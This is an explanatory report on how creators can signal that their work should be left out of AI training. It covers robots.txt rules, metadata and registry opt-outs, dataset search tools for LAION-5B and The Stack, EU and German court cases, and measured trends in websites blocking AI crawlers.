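# Training opt-out signals and dataset search tools for creators

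## How works enter training data and where an opt-out can act

A training dataset is the collection of texts, images or code from which an AI model learns. Much of this material comes from the public web, where it is gathered in bulk by crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. The people who run crawlers seldom ask authors first. Creators can use search tools to check whether their work is in a published dataset. They can also use opt-out signals, which are machine-readable requests that developers leave a work out of AI training. The signal that AI companies recognise most widely is robots.txt, a text file listing the paths on a website that the owner asks crawlers not to fetch. It was introduced in 1994 for purposes unrelated to AI.

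Whether an opt-out signal has any effect depends on when a developer comes across the work and whether the signal is still with it by then.

### From the artist's website to the model

When an illustrator posts a drawing on her own website, a crawler will eventually visit the page. It may belong to an AI company, a search engine, or Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive of web pages is used to build many training datasets. An opt-out can achieve most at this point, because a crawler that never fetches the drawing can't pass it on. But the illustrator must have her signal in place before the visit, and she may not know what the visit is for. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a September 2024 meeting held by the Internet Architecture Board, a body concerned with the internet's long-term design. Participants pointed out that many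 search engines also train models, and that many models learn from pages crawled by a third party. A site that blocks a search engine's crawler to stay out of training may also lose its place in search results.

Next, someone builds a dataset. A press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), describes how the German non-profit LAION built one for images. LAION began with an existing American dataset of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images from those addresses, used software to check whether each description matched its image, and discarded the poor matches. It then saved the remaining addresses and descriptions, but not the images themselves, in a new dataset of 5.85 billion pairs.

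LAION would thus have copied the drawing of the heron once, for the test, and published only a link to it. An opt-out signal on the server or in the file could still have kept the drawing out during that download, if LAION's software had checked for one. After publication, the illustrator can ask LAION to delete the entry, but copies of the list that other people already have will still include it.

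Because the list holds only pointers, a developer who wants to train on the heron drawing has to fetch it again from the illustrator's server, perhaps years later. If she has taken it down by then, the download fails. Taking down text seldom has this effect, since an archive like Common Crawl's holds the page itself, but developers can check again for opt-outs before training. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, notes that training often happens much later than crawling, and that a developer can re-read each site's robots.txt at that stage to catch changes. When developers filter their data before training, they can also compare it with an opt-out registry, a central list of works or web addresses whose owners refuse training.

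Training then adjusts the model's numerical parameters in response to the examples. The trained model has no separate entry for the heron that someone could later delete. Nottingham and Krishnan explain that every task uses the whole language model, and that nobody can pick out particular input data and hold it back. An opt-out that arrives after training therefore does not change the finished model, but it can keep the heron out of the next one if the developer rechecks its data before training it.

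Conditional permissions run into the same difficulty. If the illustrator allows "non-commercial only", a general-purpose model cannot apply that condition when someone uses it, so the developer must either drop the drawing or train a separate model for each combination of wishes. Some participants at the workshop also worried about older work. A drawing that went online in 2012, before its author had heard of AI training, carries no signal, and an opt-out regime treats a missing signal as permission.

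After training, many chatbots still fetch web pages while answering questions, a practice known as grounding. These may include pages from a creator's site. An opt-out signal can take effect each time a page is fetched, but one that covers only training doesn't apply.

### What happens when someone reposts the drawing

Suppose a fan saves the illustrator's picture of a heron and uploads it to a picture-sharing site. Whether her opt-out still covers that copy depends on where she put the opt-out.

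A creator may tie her opt-out to the location of her work. A robots.txt file can cover a whole site. *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer, 2024) distinguishes it from two signals that apply to a single document: the robots meta tag, which sits in the page's code, and the X-Robots-Tag, an HTTP header, which is a line the server sends with the page. All three are easy to set up for someone who runs her own domain, but they aren't part of the file, so if a fan saves it and posts it on another site, only that site's rules apply. The site's administrator writes those rules and may give the people whose work is there a partial say or none. Keller points out that even without a copy, if a site without matching rules links to a work or embeds it, the work can still end up in a dataset whose crawler obeyed robots.txt at the source.

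A creator can also put the opt-out signal inside the file. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's standards body, covers two such signals for images. One is a metadata field that states whether data mining is permitted. The other is a statement in a C2PA manifest, a record of the file's origin and history. Either signal stays with the image when someone copies the file, but it may be lost when they upload it, because websites commonly strip metadata to make files smaller and protect privacy. Copies made before the creator added the signal don't contain it, and plain text has no place to store one.

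A registry holds opt-outs separately from both the site and the file. Have I Been Trained, a search site that also takes opt-outs, is an example. Some registries store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the content and meant to survive small changes. If the illustrator has registered the heron's fingerprint, a developer can compute the fingerprint of the fan's copy and match the two, even though the copy has a new address and no metadata. A registry that lists only web addresses would miss the repost, as robots.txt does.

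Fingerprints look like the best answer to reposting, but they help only if the developer looks them up, which is hard to do for the whole web. Workshop participants thought registries could work in closed, well-known fields such as commercial music publishing but would be problematic on the open internet. Someone has to check that the person who registers a drawing of a heron drew it, settle rival claims and pay for these services. Keller, who favours public registries, conceded in 2024 that the fingerprint standard he had in mind had not yet been proven on datasets of billions of works.

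A careful creator would use several signals, but few do. IPTC counts at least ten independent mechanisms. Of the 194 publishers in its sample that block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, only 4% also have a TDMRep file, a format designed with EU law in mind. A developer that reads only one format will miss refusals in the others, but reading several requires a rule for resolving conflicts. Dinzinger and colleagues would let a signal on an individual work override one for the page or site, which makes sense for platforms where one robots.txt file covers many people's work.

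### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, and for almost three decades it was a convention without a formal specification. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 standard also known as RFC 9309, define its grammar. A file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more User-agent lines, which hold crawler names, and goes on with rules, which are Allow or Disallow lines followed by a path. The illustrator might write:

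```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /art/
Allow: /art/press/
```

The first two lines specify that the group of rules applies to GPTBot and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Each crawler looks for its own name, ignoring capitalization, and follows the rules beneath it. To decide whether it may fetch a page, it compares the page's address, starting from the first character of the path, with every rule in the group. If several rules match, it must apply the one with the longest path.

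- For `/art/heron.png` only the Disallow rule matches, so both crawlers should leave the drawing alone.
- For `/art/press/heron-small.png` both rules match. The Allow path is 11 characters long and the Disallow path 5, so the crawlers may fetch the file.
- For `/about.html` neither rule matches, and a page that no rule matches is open to them.

The order of the two rules makes no difference. Capitals in a path do, so `/Art/heron.png` would normally escape the Disallow line.

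Any other crawler may fetch everything on this site, including the heron, because no group names that crawler. The illustrator could add a group headed `User-agent: *`, which applies to every crawler without its own group. GPTBot has its own group here, so it would ignore any rules she added under the asterisk.

This design is weak for someone who objects to AI training in general. Its rules apply to named crawlers, not to uses, so the illustrator has to know which crawlers collect training data and keep watching for new ones. The file must be at the top level of the site and governs only the host that serves it, so if her pictures sit on a separate image server, that server needs its own file. If the file is missing, a crawler may fetch anything, but if the server returns an internal error, the crawler must treat the entire site as off limits, at least for a while. Crawlers may keep a copy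 of the file and should refresh it within 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to take effect.

These rules don't block crawlers. Koster and colleagues write that they "are not a form of access authorization", and a crawler that ignores them receives the heron just as a browser would. Because robots.txt is public, a Disallow line for a folder of unpublished sketches also reveals that the folder exists. An owner who wants to block access needs another measure, such as a password or a server set to refuse requests from particular crawlers.

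### The European rule and two court cases

A request can still have legal weight. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. Article 4(3) lets rightholders reserve this use, but for works online they must do so by machine-readable means. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations. Signatories to an EU code of practice published in July 2025 also promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. The code is vague about every other technique, as the lawyer Adam Rendle complained in *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025).

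Kneschke v. LAION concerns what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one picture that LAION had downloaded from a stock agency's website while building its dataset. The site prohibited, in ordinary prose, access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit in September 2024. According to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, the court leaned towards accepting the prose as a valid opt-out, but the appeal court disagreed on 10 December 2025. It found that Kneschke had not shown that software could read such a sentence in the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copy.

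The appeal court also ruled against him on a second ground, which matters more for datasets. It applied the exception for scientific research, which allows no opt-out, even though commercial developers can use LAION's list. If that ruling stands, even a perfect robots.txt file would give the illustrator no legal claim against a non-profit research group that copies her heron drawing to build a dataset. A company that later downloads the drawing to train a commercial model makes its own copy, and her reservation would apply to that copy.

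The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge agreed that the download was a reproduction but left open whether an exception covers it. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as poised to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision, which may only be a referral.

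The EU court already has a related case before it, Like Company v Google, about a Hungarian publisher's articles and the Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges on 3 November to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, but discussed them anyway. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he considers robots.txt a valid reservation and would also accept a clause in a site's terms of use if current crawlers reliably understand it. This is closer to the Hamburg judges' view than it sounds, because they asked what software could read in 2021 and he asks what it can read now. His opinion does not bind the court, which has set no date for judgment. Until it rules, an illustrator is safer opting out in robots.txt than relying on a sentence in her terms of use.

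US law has no comparable right to opt out, and courts there weigh whether a use of a work is fair. Ziff Davis v. OpenAI concerns whether robots.txt is an access control, a technical barrier that US copyright law forbids people to circumvent. The text of RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, makes that harder to argue. It says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, and it refers owners who want to control access to proper security measures such as HTTP authentication.

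## Search tools and opt-out lists for published datasets, from 2022

A robots.txt rule can only affect a crawler's future visits. In 2022 two projects set out to help people whose work was already in a training dataset: Have I Been Trained, for pictures, and Am I in The Stack?, for code. Each let creators search one published dataset and ask developers to leave their work out of future training.

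### Have I Been Trained and the Do Not Train registry

Mat Dryhurst and the musician Holly Herndon founded Spawning, the organisation behind Have I Been Trained, in September 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3*. Have I Been Trained is a site that searches LAION-5B, LAION's list of image links and captions, which Stability AI used to train early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that creators need a visual search to explore the list because it contains no pictures.

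According to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*, the illustrator with the heron can type keywords, such as her name, or upload the drawing for a reverse image search, and the site shows related pictures from the dataset. A search for her name may miss the heron because LAION took its captions from the ALT attribute, text that web pages attach to pictures mainly for people who use screen readers. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* describes shop owners who write this text to rank higher on Google. A fan who reposts the drawing may not mention the artist at all, so the image search is the better choice for finding reposts.

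When she recognises her pictures among the results, she can select them and add them to Do Not Train, Spawning's opt-out registry. She can also register her website's whole domain after proving ownership with an email from an official address. According to Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a domain entry covers all the media on the site, including drawings she posts later, but not files embedded from another server. An entry for a single picture can cover a copy on someone else's site, which her own robots.txt file cannot do. The search finds only pictures that were in LAION-5B. For others, she can use Spawning's browser extension to add files to the registry from the page where she sees them, but she has to locate each copy herself.

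Developers can consult the registry through Data Diligence, Spawning's Python package. Before a developer downloads each picture in a list like LAION-5B, the package can check the picture's address against the registry and look for an ai.txt file, Spawning's variant of robots.txt for AI training. If it finds an opt-out, the developer skips the picture. After a download, the package can read the HTTP headers that came with the file, and the developer discards the picture if the headers contain an opt-out. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argues, as Keller does, for running such checks at training time.

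Data Diligence doesn't read robots.txt, because Spawning considers rules for individual crawlers unsuited to AI training. If the illustrator has opted out only in robots.txt, a developer who relies only on the package will miss her opt-out.

### Who honoured the registry

Stability AI promised in late 2022 to honour opt-outs for Stable Diffusion 3. In early 2024, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reported that Stability had removed the registered images from the training data for that model and Stable Cascade. Spawning also lists Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, among the partners that respect opt-outs, but does not connect any Hugging Face model with the registry.

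The number usually given for the excluded works is 80 million, which is 1.4% of LAION-5B, or about 3% of its English-language part. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that only about 40,000 of the opt-outs, or one in 2,000, came through Have I Been Trained. Platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock, which could opt out whole collections at once, registered the rest. The title of The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* nevertheless credits artists with the removal. The search tool did make the problem visible to individual artists.

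Also, the 80 million figure is a count of requests, not of pictures missing from the training data. It dates from March 2023, about a year before Stability announced either model, and outsiders have little to check it against. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a later model from 2024, mentions only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data.

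### After LAION-5B went offline

In December 2023 LAION withdrew LAION-5B from Hugging Face and other public hosts because, according to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), some of its links led to images of child sexual abuse. Researchers had found more than a thousand such images. In August 2024 LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B, without the links it had identified as leading to this material.

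Neither step changed the copies that developers already had. The illustrator could therefore still learn from a match in Have I Been Trained that her heron image was in the 2022 list, but not whether it is in the reissue or in any newer model's data. Her registry entry doesn't depend on LAION-5B being online, because a developer can compare the registry with any list of links.

The larger problem is the state of Spawning's own service. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a catalogue entry written after September 2025, describes the public site as under maintenance. A companion entry, *Spawning Data Diligence*, lists the package as live, but its last release dates from October 2024 and some of its checks depend on Spawning's services. In late 2026 an illustrator can't count on the site to search or register, and any opt-outs she registered earlier help only if the developer of a new model still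 checks them.

### From a username to removal from The Stack

BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack in October 2022 as training data for models that write code. To build it, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues downloaded 137 million repositories, or project folders, from the code-hosting site GitHub (*The Stack*, 2022). They kept code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. They left out code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to use the same licence, because the copyleft community had strongly objected to training on its code. BigCode introduced a search tool for the dataset, Am I in The Stack?, in November 2022.

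BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?* lets developers check whether their code is in the dataset. They enter a GitHub username and pick a version of The Stack. The tool's code shows that it looks up the name in a table of repositories and their owners, then lists the user's repositories or reports that their code is not in The Stack. Because it doesn't compare the code itself, it won't find copies of their code in other people's repositories or code they wrote for a project that belongs to an organisation.

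If the tide program is on the list, a link opens a prefilled opt-out request as a GitHub issue, a public post normally used for reporting bugs. She can delete repositories from the request if she doesn't mind their inclusion, or write "all". Posting it from her own account proves that she owns the repositories, because BigCode compares her username with the one on the repositories. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) write in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that this takes two clicks for someone who is already logged in. The first procedure took longer because she would have had to fill in a form, wait for an invitation to a private repository and open an issue there for someone to verify by hand. She would also have had to withdraw all her public repositories or none.

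Her tide program is then queued for removal from all future versions, according to The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers. BigCode keeps a record of her request so that the program doesn't come back in a later release.

Few developers at first asked BigCode to remove their code from The Stack. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports nine requests by 31 October 2022, covering 299 repositories. BigCode removed 138 of these, and the other 161 were not in the dataset because they had no permissive licence. When BigCode processed the data for StarCoder, a model it released in May 2023, 44 people had opted out. Users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. Later, a commenter in the Hugging Face discussion *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 requests on GitHub.

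These numbers don't measure how many developers object, because developers could opt out only if they had heard of the dataset. Hughes and colleagues also report interviews and workshops with 50 participants in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But many participants worked in research, and the group was not representative of GitHub users.

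### Old versions and slow removals

A removal takes effect in the next version, so the developer depends on BigCode to release one and on other people to switch to it. BigCode's *Datasets* describes a plan to update every three months, but the wait was far longer for the first generation of The Stack. According to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, v1.2 left out repositories whose owners had asked by 9 February 2023. The next version, v1.3, extended this to requests made before 29 July 2026, almost three and a half years later. The commenter who counted 1,700 requests had also noticed that code covered by the earliest requests still seemed to be in the dataset.

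People who downloaded an older version may also keep using it. BigCode requires them to agree to update to the most recent usable version, and emails them when that version changes. But it can't delete the copies on their computers, and updating doesn't affect models they have already trained.

A developer with the username arborelia complained about both problems in *Legal issue(s)*, writing that v2.1 no longer contained their repositories but that Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, which did. BigCode had used v2.0.1 to train StarCoder2, its 2024 model. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that they handled opt-outs before training, while arborelia says that the dataset did not reflect requests from the preceding year, which were most of them. Both may be right if BigCode stopped collecting requests well before it trained the model. Every training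 run needs a cut-off date, but that does not justify still distributing the older version. Another user of the dataset offered to leave arborelia's code out of their own training, but everyone else with a copy of v2.0.1 would have to do the same.

Copies within GitHub are harder to deal with. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that the opt-out applies to individual repositories, while licences often allow other people to copy the code into theirs. Such copying is common; only about a tenth of the 51.76 billion files that Kocetkov and colleagues found were unique. If someone has copied the tide program, the developer's request doesn't cover that copy.

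Contributors to shared projects have even less say, because the repository's owner decides for all of them. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion among users of the operating system NixOS, one contributor wanted the project's repositories removed but had no authority to ask on the organisation's behalf. Others wanted their work to stay in, because models trained on it would be better at helping people with NixOS.

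The discussion concerned The Stack v3, which Hugging Face released in 2026 from a crawl of GitHub completed in August 2025. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* directs developers to the same lookup tool and opt-out procedure. In its fuller documentation, Hugging Face promises to remove opted-out repositories before each patch release. The dataset contains the code itself, whereas v2 contained only identifiers for files in a separate archive. Anyone who has downloaded v3 can therefore train on the tide program without fetching the program again, even if its author has since deleted it from GitHub.

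### Permissive licences and the demand for consent

Some developers reject the opt-out procedure because BigCode collected their code before asking them. In the *Opt-out form* discussion, a Hugging Face representative called The Stack a "great practical middle ground" and more consensual than the usual practice of copying GitHub in secret. The developer who had objected replied that this was a false dichotomy, since BigCode could have asked permission. The representative agreed that an opt-in dataset would be good and invited someone to lead the work. A preference for opt-in was also a recurring reason people gave BigCode for opting out. Others thought it unfair to use their code without payment, worried about legal liability for what a model might produce from it, or considered their code too poor to learn from.

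The main counterargument is that these developers had already given permission. The MIT licence, the most common one in the repositories that Kocetkov and colleagues collected, lets anyone use and copy the software "without restriction" as long as copies include the copyright notice. One participant in the NixOS discussion said that people with strong views about how others use their code should express them when they choose a licence, rather than long afterwards. A commenter in *Opt-out form* accepted that the Apache 2.0 licence amounts to consent as far as copyright goes, but doubted that this consent is informed, because the licence was written some twenty years ago, long before today's language models. Hughes and colleagues treat an open-source licence as a sign of willingness to share, but offer the opt-out because many developers chose their licences before such models existed.

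The argument from licences for the first generation of The Stack is strong on copying but weak on attribution. Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause. However, under the dataset's terms of use, users must comply with such clauses where they apply, and the MIT licence requires its notice to be included in all copies and substantial portions. BigCode records where each file came from so that users can comply, but leaves them to provide the attribution.

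The argument covers much less of the later versions. Lozhkov and colleagues included files for which they found no licence, and v3 also includes such files. According to a second complaint titled *Legal issue(s)*, developers of unlicensed code have reserved all their rights, and an opt-out is no defence to copyright infringement. These developers haven't agreed to the training, though a court might still allow it on other grounds, such as fair use in the United States.

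BigCode's selection therefore protects developers who chose copyleft licences more than those who attached no licence. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded copyleft code without being asked, partly because they were unsure how its developers felt about training, even though those developers had permitted reuse on conditions. Developers who attached no licence have not permitted any reuse, yet they must find the lookup tool and object. In their case the opt-out has to substitute for permission, so the demand that BigCode ask first is much harder to dismiss.

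Restricting training data can make a model perform worse. In 2022, Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python code and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With up to 100 attempts at each problem, a model trained on permissively licensed code solved 37%, compared with 44% for one trained on code under any licence or none. The model trained on permissive code still matched OpenAI's Codex model of similar size, which solved 36%. An opt-in dataset would probably be much smaller, and the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on one would perform.

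### What a missing match means

Both tools work only where a developer publishes its training data or names a public dataset it used. Lozhkov and colleagues note that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder released their models but not their data, so creators cannot tell whether that data included their work. Even a company that names a public dataset may have used others. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* lists Nvidia and JetBrains among the companies that trained models on earlier versions of The Stack, but searching The Stack can't show what else they trained on.

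If the developer searches for her username and finds nothing, she learns only that BigCode's table doesn't list her for that version. The tide program may be in the dataset under another owner's name, and any company may have copied it directly from GitHub. She learns more from a match, but it doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on her code. For example, BigCode trained SantaCoder only on the Python, Java and JavaScript parts of The Stack, so a tide program in Fortran could be in the dataset without having been used to train that model.

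Creators can't search datasets that companies keep private, so they need an opt-out signal that doesn't depend on finding their work first. From 2023, many websites turned to robots.txt for this.

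## Websites begin to block AI crawlers, 2023–2024

Before August 2023, a website owner could use robots.txt to block Common Crawl's crawler, or all crawlers at once, but could not single out OpenAI's training crawler because OpenAI had not published its name. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT New Web Crawler* (2023), OpenAI published the name, GPTBot, and the crawler's IP addresses on 7 August. ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler* adds that OpenAI put these details in its online documentation without announcing them. Google introduced its own name, Google-Extended, on 28 September. Romain's *An update on web publisher controls* (2023) explains that publishers had asked for more control over how AI products use their content.

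Many large websites began using these names to block AI crawlers within months. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked this change across 14,000 web domains and concluded that the open supply of training data is shrinking fast. The paper documented a steep rise in refusals, but the loss of data was smaller than headlines about the paper suggested.

### What the three names cover

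If the illustrator wants to refuse GPTBot, Common Crawl and Google's AI training, she can write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

The single slash covers her whole site. OpenAI treats a rule against GPTBot as a request not to train its models on the site's content. The rule does not affect OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, or ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when needed to answer a user's question. In 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation treated opt-outs from GPTBot and ChatGPT-User as the same. OpenAI now warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit, so an unchanged file may no longer have the same effect.

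CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl's archive, which is free to researchers, companies and individuals, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A rule against CCBot therefore affects what all of them can get from the archive in future.

Google-Extended is a control name that no crawler uses when requesting a page, so the illustrator can't find it in her server's logs or block it there. Googlebot and Google's other crawlers fetch her pages as before. According to Google, the rule determines whether it may use those pages to train Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, its service for software developers. The rule doesn't affect whether her site appears in Google Search or how high it ranks. She can see that Googlebot visited, but she has to trust Google about what it does with the pages afterwards.

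### How a page gets past a GPTBot rule

Suppose the illustrator blocks only GPTBot, and her site has a long page about how she drew the heron. GPTBot doesn't fetch the page, but CCBot can, because no rule applies to it. If it does, Common Crawl adds the text to its next release, and someone then filters that release into a training dataset that any AI company can download. Common Crawl takes only a sample of each site, so it may miss her page.

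The company that downloads it could even be OpenAI. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) notes that datasets refined from Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. OpenAI does not state in its crawler documentation whether her GPTBot rule would lead it to remove her page from such a dataset.

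Many sites that opt out by naming crawlers do not block CCBot. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined websites in five Central European countries in October 2026 and found that the share of such sites that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

A rule against CCBot alone would not be enough, because companies also run their own crawlers. In August 2025, the health site Healthline had separate rules for at least six names, including GPTBot, CCBot, Applebot-Extended and ClaudeBot, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025).

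### How "Consent in Crisis" measured restrictions

Longpre and colleagues belong to the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers. They studied three public text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all derived from Common Crawl. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, while the other two draw on crawls up to 2023. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that had supplied the most text to each dataset. Because the three lists overlap, this gave about 3,950 domains, which they call the head. They added 10,000 domains drawn at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets.

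To see how each site's rules had changed, the researchers used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. They collected monthly copies of each domain's home page, robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, where the archive had them.

The researchers sorted the robots.txt rules for each crawler into seven grades, from no file at all, through rules about search pages or particular folders, to a ban on the whole site. A domain counted as restricted if it completely banned a crawler from at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. A site that banned only the Internet Archive would therefore count, while the illustrator's earlier rule against `/art/` would not, although it covers most of her drawings.

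Terms of service are written in prose, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o model classify them by, for example, whether they prohibited crawling, AI use, both, or either one under certain conditions. The model's classifications for crawling and AI matched the researchers' own labels about 89% of the time across 100 web addresses.

Finally, they weighted the domains by tokens, the words and parts of words that language models divide text into. If a newspaper supplied 50 million tokens to C4 and the illustrator's site supplied 5,000, the newspaper's robots.txt would count 10,000 times as much as hers. For a whole dataset, they combined their observations of the head with an estimate for all other domains based on the random sample. This weighting suits a developer who wants to know how much text is affected, but it does not show how many creators object.

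### Why the press figures differ

Robots.txt restrictions covered about 1% of all tokens in the three datasets in mid-2023 and between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the domains that contributed the most text, the share rose within a year from less than 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the dataset. The sharp rise began just after OpenAI and Google published the names that sites could use in robots.txt to block them. Most of the sites that imposed a full ban had already used robots.txt to restrict some folders or search pages, so their owners were familiar with it.

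Journalists and commentators picked out several percentages from the study, which are easy to confuse:

| Figure for April 2024 | Text it is a share of | What restricts the text |
|---|---|---|
| about 5% | all tokens in C4, with similar results for RefinedWeb and Dolma | robots.txt |
| over 25% | tokens from the most important domains across the three datasets | robots.txt |
| 28% | tokens from the most important domains in C4 | robots.txt |
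| 45% | all tokens in C4 | terms of service |
| nearly 45% | tokens from news sites among the most important domains | robots.txt |

None of these figures is a percentage of websites, but 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* reported that about 5% of the 14,000 websites had blocked AI crawlers. When the researchers counted domains without weighting them, they found full bans at 26.5% of the top 2,000 and 3.4% of the random sample. Those rates imply that roughly a tenth of the 14,000 had a ban, about twice what 404 Media reported. The paper's abstract makes the mistake easy because it gives 5% "of all tokens" alongside 28% of "critical sources".

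The gap between 26.5% and 3.4% matters more to creators than any of the press figures. News sites and periodicals make up half of the top 2,000 domains but only 5% of the random sample, in which 71% are organisational or personal websites. The illustrator's site resembles those in the random sample, where full bans were still rare in 2024.

The 45% figure for terms of service is the total share restricted as of April 2024, not the increase over the previous year. Restrictions on crawling in terms of service grew by between 26% and 53% in relative terms during that year, so about two-thirds or more of the text they covered in April 2024 was already restricted a year earlier. The reported margin of error for C4 is about 15 percentage points in either direction.

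### Stricter rules for OpenAI

Websites blocked OpenAI's crawlers far more often than those of its competitors. In the head of C4, 25.9% of tokens came from domains that banned OpenAI's crawlers. The share was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI control, 4.9% for Cohere and 4.1% for Meta. Only 1.0% of tokens came from domains that banned Google's search crawler, so most owners who objected to AI still wanted search engines to find them.

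Anthropic and Common Crawl probably have the same figure because Anthropic's policy was to respect rules against CCBot as well as its own crawler, ClaudeBot. Few website owners had heard of ClaudeBot, which appeared 45 times in the files the researchers analysed, compared with 5,005 times for CCBot. Some owners who wanted to refuse Anthropic used the wrong name. About 4.5% of websites banned "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, and Anthropic told the researchers that it did not use either of the first two names.

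Longpre told 404 Media that owners block OpenAI most because they can't keep up with all the crawlers. OpenAI is the best-known company, and many owners who block it might also want to block others. But some of the differences are deliberate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers with licensing agreements allowed OpenAI's crawlers and banned others. Using data from the internet company Cloudflare, *terms.txt* (2026) reports that websites disallow GPTBot by name more often than any other AI crawler, and also allow it more often than any other.

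### When robots.txt and the terms disagree

Longpre and colleagues also compared each site's robots.txt with its terms of service. In the head of C4, 35.1% of tokens came from domains whose terms prohibited crawling but whose robots.txt did not restrict it. Another 20.3% came from domains that restricted crawling in robots.txt but had no corresponding terms.

In their cross-tabulation, a site's terms and its robots.txt seldom agreed on a complete refusal. Terms that prohibited crawling covered about 60% of the tokens, but only about 11% came from domains that combined such terms with a full ban in robots.txt. Some owners may have written their terms to stop people from copying the site, without thinking of AI. Others may have wanted to let search engines in despite the blanket prohibition in their terms.

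Robots.txt also could not express many of the conditions that website owners put in their terms of service, such as a ban on commercial use or on building a competing service. An owner who permits non-commercial use may block a crawler to keep companies out, and so shut out a university too.

### The forecast and later counts

Longpre and colleagues forecast their monthly series a year ahead with a statistical model that predicts each value from earlier values, earlier errors and a repeating seasonal pattern. They expected robots.txt restrictions to cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens by April 2025, and another 7 to 11 points in the head. They expected terms-of-service restrictions to rise by 6 to 10 points across the full datasets.

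The model assumes that recent patterns continue, which the researchers call "a very strong assumption", since lawsuits or new company policies could alter them. Its forecasts also warrant caution because only nine of the 100 months in the series, starting in August 2023, reflect the period after OpenAI published GPTBot's name. Blocking could slow after an initial burst, once the most motivated website owners have acted, or speed up as others copy them.

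Later counts show that restrictions persisted. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully banned GPTBot, 9.5% CCBot and 8.9% Google-Extended. Among the top thousand, 25.2% banned GPTBot. These figures cannot confirm the forecast because they are shares of websites ranked by visits, whereas the forecast concerns shares of text in datasets collected years earlier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used Common Crawl's stored robots.txt files to reconstruct past restrictions, and found that the share of pages closed to GPTBot rose after the summer of 2023, while the share closed to Google's search crawler stayed stable.

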